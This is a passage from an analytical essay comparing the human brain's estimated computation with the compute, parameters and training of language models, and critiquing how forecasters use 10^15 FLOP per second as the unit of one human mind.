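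The comparison also depends on how much of the brain one counts. Carlsmith's figure covers seeing, moving and everything else that brains do. If areas specialised for language accounted for 5% of the brain's activity, one could compare the model with 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s instead. But the model's abilities don't correspond to a definite fraction of the brain. Mistral Large 4 also interprets images and solves programming problems, for which people use much more than their language areas.

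The estimate also depends on the assumed average firing rate. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on neuromorphic engineering, uses 0.7 spikes per second, which gives 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second for the whole brain.

Several of these changes can apply together. A model that writes 100 hidden tokens per visible one while attending to a million earlier tokens needs about 10^15 FLOP/s, even without extra copies. The computation needed for a task is everything the machine has to do to finish it in the time allowed, including hidden tokens, attention and parallel attempts. It excludes other users' conversations and the parameters that the model skips.

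### What one parameter is worth

At 10 tokens per second, Mistral Large 4 uses its average parameter about once every two seconds. The average synapse receives a spike about once every one to ten seconds. Because these rates are close, the thousandfold gap in FLOP/s comes mostly from the gap in the number of connections. A model with 10^15 parameters and the same share active would need about 10^15 FLOP/s to run at the same speed. How to interpret the gap therefore depends on whether a parameter can do what a synapse does.

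A parameter is like a synapse in that both determine how strongly one unit affects another, and learning changes both. Wright and colleagues, who want to build very large models into physical materials, use this analogy to argue that today's models may be too small. Brains have about 10^14 synapses, and their neurons behave in more complicated ways than artificial ones, so Wright and colleagues think it reasonable to hypothesise that human-level intelligence may require 10^15 parameters, or perhaps even 10^18 or 10^21. They don't claim to know whether future AI will need such large models.

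One reason to doubt this argument is that a model applies the same weights to every token it reads, while a brain, as Byrnes suggested, may need a separate synapse for each place where it uses the same piece of knowledge. If a typical piece of knowledge takes up 100 synapses for this reason, a brain with 10^14 synapses holds no more knowledge than a model with 10^12 parameters. Nobody knows the real number, which probably varies a lot between parts of the brain.

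Comparing bits stored instead of connections also narrows the gap. At 4.7 bits per synapse, an estimate from rat brains, 10^14 synapses store 4.7 × 10^14 bits. Roughly a trillion parameters at 16 bits each store about 1.7 × 10^13. The brain therefore has 28 times as much storage, compared with 95 times as many connections. If a synapse stores only one bit, the storage ratio is about six. Some of a model's 16 bits are unnecessary, though, since engineers often cut a trained model's weights to 8 or 4 bits with little loss.

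A synapse's strength can change within milliseconds, as recent spikes use up its supply of neurotransmitter, and learning can change it for years. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers, and the model keeps track of the current conversation in separate memory. In the made-up 60-layer model, this memory holds 480,000 numbers for each token, so a million-token conversation would need almost 5 × 10^11 numbers, nearly half the number of parameters in Mistral Large 4. Comparing synapses with weights alone therefore leaves out some of the model's storage.

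Dendrites are the best argument for Wright and colleagues' view. If a synapse's effect depends on the activity of neighbouring synapses, imitating it may take many parameters, as it did when Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a single cortical neuron. But imitating a neuron exactly is a different goal from building something equally useful.

If Hinton is right that language models hold much more knowledge than any person in about a hundredth as many connections, the brain probably needs its extra synapses for something else, perhaps for learning from little experience. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 80 years would read about 10^10 tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, reports that Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, was trained on 17 trillion tokens. That is about 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the reader has at least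 10,000 synapses per token.

The reader also sees, hears and touches things, so counting tokens understates a person's experience. Hinton's comparison is about facts that people have written down, while a person's synapses also hold the ability to ride a bicycle and recognise hundreds of faces. His remark is good evidence against treating one synapse as equivalent to one parameter, but it doesn't establish a different ratio.

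### How many lifetimes a training run takes

Training needs its own comparison, between one total amount of FLOP and another. The usual estimate is

training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the same formula and explains that the factor of six covers both running the model forwards, which takes two FLOP per parameter, and tracing errors backwards, which takes about four. The paper reports its totals in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work done in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s, the rate commonly given for a human brain.

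A lifetime of 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, then comes to 10^24 FLOP. Trinity Large has 13 billion active parameters, so the formula gives

6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or 1.3 lifetimes. Qwen3-8B, a dense model small enough for a gaming card, took 1.7 lifetimes by the same formula because its developers used 36 trillion tokens.

Mistral Large 4 took more computation to train. Franzen reports that Mistral trained it for about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, while Maier says 3,800. If 4,000 chips each sustained 7.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a third of what such a chip can do at 16 bits, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in two months, or 16 lifetimes of brain computation. Outside estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, are around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes.

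These numbers depend on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computation. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s implies 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over a lifetime, so training Grok 4 used as much computation as 5 to 50,000 lifetimes.

The developers of the leading closed models have not published their training compute, and newer models don't always use more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. OpenAI had focused on post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run, and applied it to a smaller model.

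### Lifetime or evolution

Measuring a model's training in human lifetimes assumes that training corresponds to growing up. Others think it corresponds to evolution, which produced the brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, for which Open Philanthropy wanted Carlsmith's figure, considered both and put a lifetime at about 10^24 FLOP and evolution at about 10^41. By these estimates, training Grok 4 took 500 times as much computation as a lifetime and about 10^14 times less than evolution.

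The argument for comparing a training run to a lifetime, rather than to evolution, is that the genome is too small to contain the strengths of the brain's synapses. Human DNA has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits. Storing the strengths of 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits each would take almost 80,000 times as many. The genome is more like the short program that sets up a neural network and tells it how to learn. On this view, the counterpart of evolution is the work of researchers who invent and test such programs. The totals for training runs leave out the researchers' failed experiments.

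The argument for counting evolution as part of the brain's training is that a newborn's brain is very different from a network with random weights. A foal can stand within hours of birth, and children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model reads. Even a small genome can set up many useful connections, because one rule can apply to millions of cells. This good starting point may save a lot of learning, which a model that starts from random weights may have to do during training.

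Even if that is right, 10^41 FLOP is a strange measure of what evolution contributed. Nearly all of that computation went into finding food and avoiding predators. Natural selection acted only on which animals left descendants, which provides very little information per lifetime of neural activity. An engineer would not have to repeat all of it to find a good starting point.

Language models don't start from nothing either, since they train on text by people who learned from their own lives and from each other. A model can train on a proof that took a mathematician years to find, but the mathematician's brain activity isn't in the total for the model or for a student who reads the same proof.

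A lifetime of brain computation seems the better match for training, since both involve adjusting connections in response to experience. But it can't be used to predict how much computation training will require. Trinity Large and Qwen3-8B were each trained with more computation than a brain does in a lifetime at the common estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, and both are far from doing everything that a 32-year-old can do. Either that estimate is too low, or brains learn more from each FLOP than current methods do, or the difference comes from what the brain has at birth.

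### What models could do in late 2026

Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes on practice tasks. The company says the model led the open-weight models on FrontierCode 2.0 with 19.7%. That test measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. The model scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line.

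The best closed models do better, though their sizes are secret. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) collects the developers' own results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, and 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. With tools, it answered 74.2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On AutomationBench it scored 51.4%, against 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

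Unlike these tests, a job isn't made up of separate tasks with clear answers. A report by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, discusses a survey that Anthropic published about its earlier model Claude Mythos Preview. Only 4 of the 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months to improve the software around it. Anthropic also reported that staff merged eight times as many lines of code. People's own estimates of their productivity gains were lower, at around four times in Anthropic's report and two times in METR's own work, and both organisations urged caution about these estimates.

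A model's abilities can change surprisingly much while its size stays the same. Mistral Large 4 scored 28% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 at its preview and 41% after three more weeks of training, while using 30% fewer output tokens. Its arithmetic per token presumably did not change, since it had the same number of active parameters.

OpenAI's models show a similar pattern over a longer period. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, published a measure of how well its models predict text before post-training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that the 13 models improved on this measure about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although GPT-5.2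 came out almost three years later and is much more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

OpenAI measured all the models on a small set of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The main difficulty with the data, which Pachocki himself lists according to Mint's *Explained*, is that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its score. Reasoning also makes the model compute much more for each answer, which shows up in the number of tokens but not in the number of parameters or the FLOP per token.

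### Successes, failures and the minimum

When a model does a task as well as a person, the computation it used is enough for that task. This is the strongest kind of evidence about sufficient compute, because it needs no theory of what neurons do. Suppose Mistral Large 4 uses five million tokens to complete programming work that takes a person an hour. To finish in an hour, it must process about 1,400 tokens per second, which takes 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That rate is enough for this task, though the minimum may be lower.

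A model's failure at a task shows much less about how many parameters the task needs than a success does. At its preview, Mistral Large 4 failed some Terminal-Bench tasks that it could do three weeks later with the same number of parameters, so its size was not the reason it had failed. Mistral says that the gains from further practice show no sign of levelling off, so nobody knows what a model with 49 billion active parameters could do at its best. Wright and colleagues may still be right that some abilities need far more parameters. Evidence for that from a model would have to come from one that had stopped improving under every known kind of training, and even then a better method might turn up.

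Models that write good code on 10^12 to 10^14 FLOP/s are evidence that such work doesn't need 10^17. They provide little evidence about tasks the tests don't cover, such as guiding a hand through surgery while watching the patient's blood pressure. If one such task needs 10^15 FLOP/s, then matching the brain needs at least that much, even if a model can write code with less.

Learning on the job is another task that the tests mostly leave out. A new employee gets better over months, while a model begins each conversation with the same weights and can use only what fits in its memory for that conversation. By the training formula, a model that learned from every token as it worked would need six FLOP per active parameter instead of two, which would triple the simplest count to 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The increase is this small because the formula assumes that one pass over each token is enough to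 learn from it. An employee may need to hear an instruction only once, but current models need trillions of tokens to learn what they know.

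## Using 10^15 FLOP per second as a unit of one human mind

Forecasters often estimate how much thinking a data centre could do by dividing its FLOP/s by the brain's. Using Carlsmith's 10^15, they would estimate that a company with 10^20 FLOP/s has enough computing for 100,000 minds. If 10^15 is sufficient for a mind, the company could run at least that many with the right software, and perhaps many more, but if 10^15 is the minimum, it could run at most that many. How many it will run depends on how much computing real programs use, which can't be determined from either interpretation.

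Carlsmith argued only that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not sufficient. Later writers have used the number for other purposes, and several changed its meaning.

### What a human-level worker would cost to run

The largest change comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply the probabilities of ten necessary steps and get a 0.4% chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. The least likely step, at 16%, is that running the equivalent of one human worker will cost less than $25 an hour.

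Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe Carlsmith as estimating the FLOP/s "being performed" in a brain, and say that his four methods converge on 10^15 to 10^21. Carlsmith was estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to match a brain, and his methods do not converge on that range. The limit method gives 10^21 only as a ceiling, and the other three allow figures well below 10^15. Their range starts at 10^15, the middle of Carlsmith's main range, and ends at 10^21, which he gives less than a 10% chance of being too low.

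They then argue that even 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second is too low by a factor of 100,000. They attribute a factor of 1,000 to the complexity of real neurons, citing a network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cortical neuron. The other factor of 100 is for timing, because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second and must keep computing whether to fire. They say that counting only the spikes is "like estimating file sizes by counting the 1s".

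The timing objection is based on a misreading of Carlsmith, who budgets for firing decisions separately and allows up to 10^17 FLOP/s for them. The analogy also concerns storage rather than arithmetic. A program that adds a column of mostly zeros can skip the zeros and still get the right total. The complexity objection is a real disagreement with Carlsmith, though it rests on a study that he had given little weight.

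To forecast a price, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders need to estimate how much computing the first affordable systems will use. They recognise that this could differ greatly from the amount a brain does, so they spread their probability evenly over ten ranges, from less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain to more than 100,000 brains. Their brain estimate sets the centre of that spread.

The table changes only the brain estimate and keeps their spread, their forecast for chips and their other nine probabilities. The first row uses their estimate. The other rows divide their whole range by 1,000, 100,000 or 10 million, so that it starts at the top, middle or bottom of Carlsmith's range. The costs use their assumption that an Nvidia H100 chip delivers 10^15 useful FLOP/s for $2.50 an hour.

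| Low end of range for one brain, FLOP/s | Hourly cost on 2023 chips | Chance of falling below $25 | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | $250,000 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 10^17 | $250 | 46% | 1.1% |
| 10^15 | $2.50 | 66% | 1.6% |
| 10^13 | 2.5 cents | 85% | 2.1% |

The "<1%" in the paper's title therefore depends on the high brain estimate, but the final probability stays low in every row because of the other steps. One of those steps, producing enough chips and power, would also become more likely if each worker needed less computing. Even if that step were certain, the probability in the last row would only be about 5%.

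Their energy argument changes much more. At 10^21 FLOP/s, each AI worker would draw about a gigawatt, and 100 million of them would use roughly as much power as the Earth receives from the sun. At 10^15 FLOP/s, each would need one chip and about 1.4 kilowatts, and 100 million would use 140 gigawatts.

The economic model *GATE* also includes an estimate of the compute needed to perform the tasks that are hardest to automate. It starts from 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, multiplies that by about thirty because the brain is "highly efficient", and labels the result, 10^24 FLOP a year, the "minimum runtime compute cost". But if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, the minimum can't be thirty times higher. The number makes more sense as a guess about the first systems people build, which may be less efficient than a brain. The model allows for a factor of 100 either way, giving a range of about 3 × 10^14 to 3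 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Even the low end is thirty times Carlsmith's lowest estimate.

### How many minds the world's chips could run

Derek Shiller of the research group Rethink Priorities uses Carlsmith's number in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* to estimate how many AI systems might one day seem to deserve moral concern. He defines digital minds as systems with features such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence. He estimates demand for them from possible uses, such as virtual friends and research assistants. To estimate supply, he multiplies the FLOP/s of the world's AI chips by the share that might run digital minds, then divides by the FLOP/s each mind needs.

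An estimate of how much computation is enough to match the brain suits this purpose fairly well. Dividing the chips' total FLOP per second by it gives a number of minds they could run with the right software, and more efficient software could only raise that number. Shiller also stays closer to Carlsmith's meaning than most later writers do.

However, his main supply estimates use a much smaller unit, the 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s that Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, needs to process 100 tokens per second. He concludes that computing is unlikely to be the main limit on the number of digital minds. The table tests that conclusion for 2035, using his moderate scenario of 7.45 × 10^24 FLOP/s worldwide and his median demand estimate of 253 million minds.

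| FLOP/s per mind | Minds that 0.1% of the chips could run | Share of chips needed for 253 million minds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^12 | 5.3 billion | 0.005% |
| 10^13 | 745 million | 0.03% |
| 10^15 | 7.5 million | 3.4% |
| 10^17 | 75,000 | 340% |

Shiller thinks the share devoted to digital minds will most likely be between 0.001% and 0.1%. His conclusion therefore holds at 10^13 FLOP/s but not at 10^15, unless people devote far more of their computing to digital minds than he expects. At 10^17, all the AI chips in the world would not be enough. The last column assumes that all the minds run continuously, but Shiller expects a virtual friend to run for only about six hours a week. If every mind ran for six hours a week and they took turns on the same chips, the figure in the 10^17 row would fall to about 12%.

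Shiller gives two reasons to use a smaller unit than a whole brain. Much of the brain controls the body and processes the senses, so he suggests that the parts needed for a mind might take only 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s. He also expects future AI to look more like today's models than like brains. He lists the large language model Llama 3 405B at 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, almost the same as a human brain, but his own formula of two FLOP per parameter per token gives 8 × 10^13, a tenth as much.

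Even if everyone agreed on the brain's FLOP/s, they could still disagree about how many minds a machine is running. Shiller notes that one model on one group of chips might talk to a hundred users as a hundred different friends. He chooses to count the friends, but someone else could count one model. A machine with 10^17 FLOP/s might also run a hundred minds at human speed or one mind a hundred times faster, and dividing by 10^15 gives 100 in both cases.

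### Brains as a yardstick for civilisations

Sharma borrows the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation commands about 10^16 watts, roughly the energy that reaches a planet from its star. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13. Sharma calculates the computing that each civilisation could support as

FLOP/s = share of power used for computing × total power × 10^12 FLOP per joule.

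He then divides by 10^16 FLOP/s to convert the result to brain-equivalents. If humanity spent all its energy on computing, it could run 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or two billion brain-equivalents. He estimates that the AI hardware of 2024 supplied between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents.

Sharma needs only a conventional equivalence between 10^15 FLOP/s and one human mind, and he says that this is all he has. The choice of figure does not affect his comparisons between civilisations. A Type I civilisation could support 500 times as much computing as humanity today, and this ratio would be the same if a brain were equivalent to 10^13 or 10^20 FLOP/s, because the conversion factor cancels out.

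The choice of unit matters when he compares machines with people. He writes that a Type I civilisation using 1% of its power for computing would have "roughly one digital mind per inhabitant", which treats 10^15 FLOP/s as one mind. That civilisation would have 10^26 FLOP/s for ten billion people. Each person would have a thousand brain-equivalents at 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, but only a tenth of one at 10^17.

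Sharma also treats one brain-equivalent per person as the point at which everyone could have an AI assistant running continuously. But an assistant doesn't need to match a brain. On the simplest count, a language model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token needs about 10^12 FLOP/s to write ten tokens per second. Running one for each of ten billion people would take about 10^22 FLOP/s, which is about the top of Sharma's estimate for 2024. His argument depends on how much computation a useful assistant needs, and the brain is a poor guide to that.

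### Counting workers by their output

Economists care about the number of AI workers because a labour force that grew as fast as the supply of chips might make the whole economy grow much faster. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates the number in two ways. Around September 2025, the chips OpenAI used to run its models could do about 10^25 FLOP a day. One estimate divides this by the daily computation of a brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s around the clock, which gives about 100,000 workers.

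Epoch AI prefers to count tokens. It estimates that OpenAI's model GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion a day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, that is about 240,000 tokens a day, so OpenAI has the equivalent of 80 million workers. But tests by METR suggest that GPT-5 needs 100,000 to a million tokens for a programming task that takes a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

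It describes the brain-based count as about 500 times smaller, but 100,000 is only 70 times smaller than 7 million. Part of that 70-fold gap comes from working hours, because the token method assumes each worker works eight hours a day and the brain method assumes 24. With eight-hour days, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of 7 million.

A factor of 20 is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation the brain does. At 10^13 FLOP/s per worker, OpenAI's chips would match 35 million workers, and at 10^17 they would match only 3,500. Seven million workers sharing 10^25 FLOP over an eight-hour day would use about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s each, within Carlsmith's range.

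The token count is the better basis for a claim about workers, because it starts from what a real system uses to do a piece of work. It covers only tasks the system can do, and Epoch AI warns that its 7 million digital workers could not replace 7 million employees. Dividing available computing power by the brain's FLOP/s counts workers that could do every human task only if they ran software that nobody has.

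### When the unit is safe to use

The brain-equivalent is defensible as a unit for the same reason horsepower is. An engine rated at 100 horsepower can't do everything that 100 horses can, and nobody expects it to. Saying that a country's computing power is closer to that of a city's brains than a continent's helps readers, provided that the writer gives the FLOP/s and the conversion rate, and the conclusion would still hold if that rate were 100 times higher or lower.

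Writers on AI, though, don't agree on the size of a brain the way engineers agree on the size of a horsepower. A cluster with 10^21 FLOP/s equals a million brains at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 100,000 at Sharma's 10^16, and between one and ten on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate. Two articles could give different counts for the same machines and disagree only about the unit.

The unit does not help predict when human-level AI will arrive. Customers could already rent an H100 for $4.76 an hour in 2023, so if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, the hardware to run one human-level worker was cheap by then and the software was missing. Including the cost of training does not fix the method. A lifetime of brain computation, about 10^24 FLOP, would cost roughly $700,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour, and developers have already trained models with more computation than that without matching people at everything.
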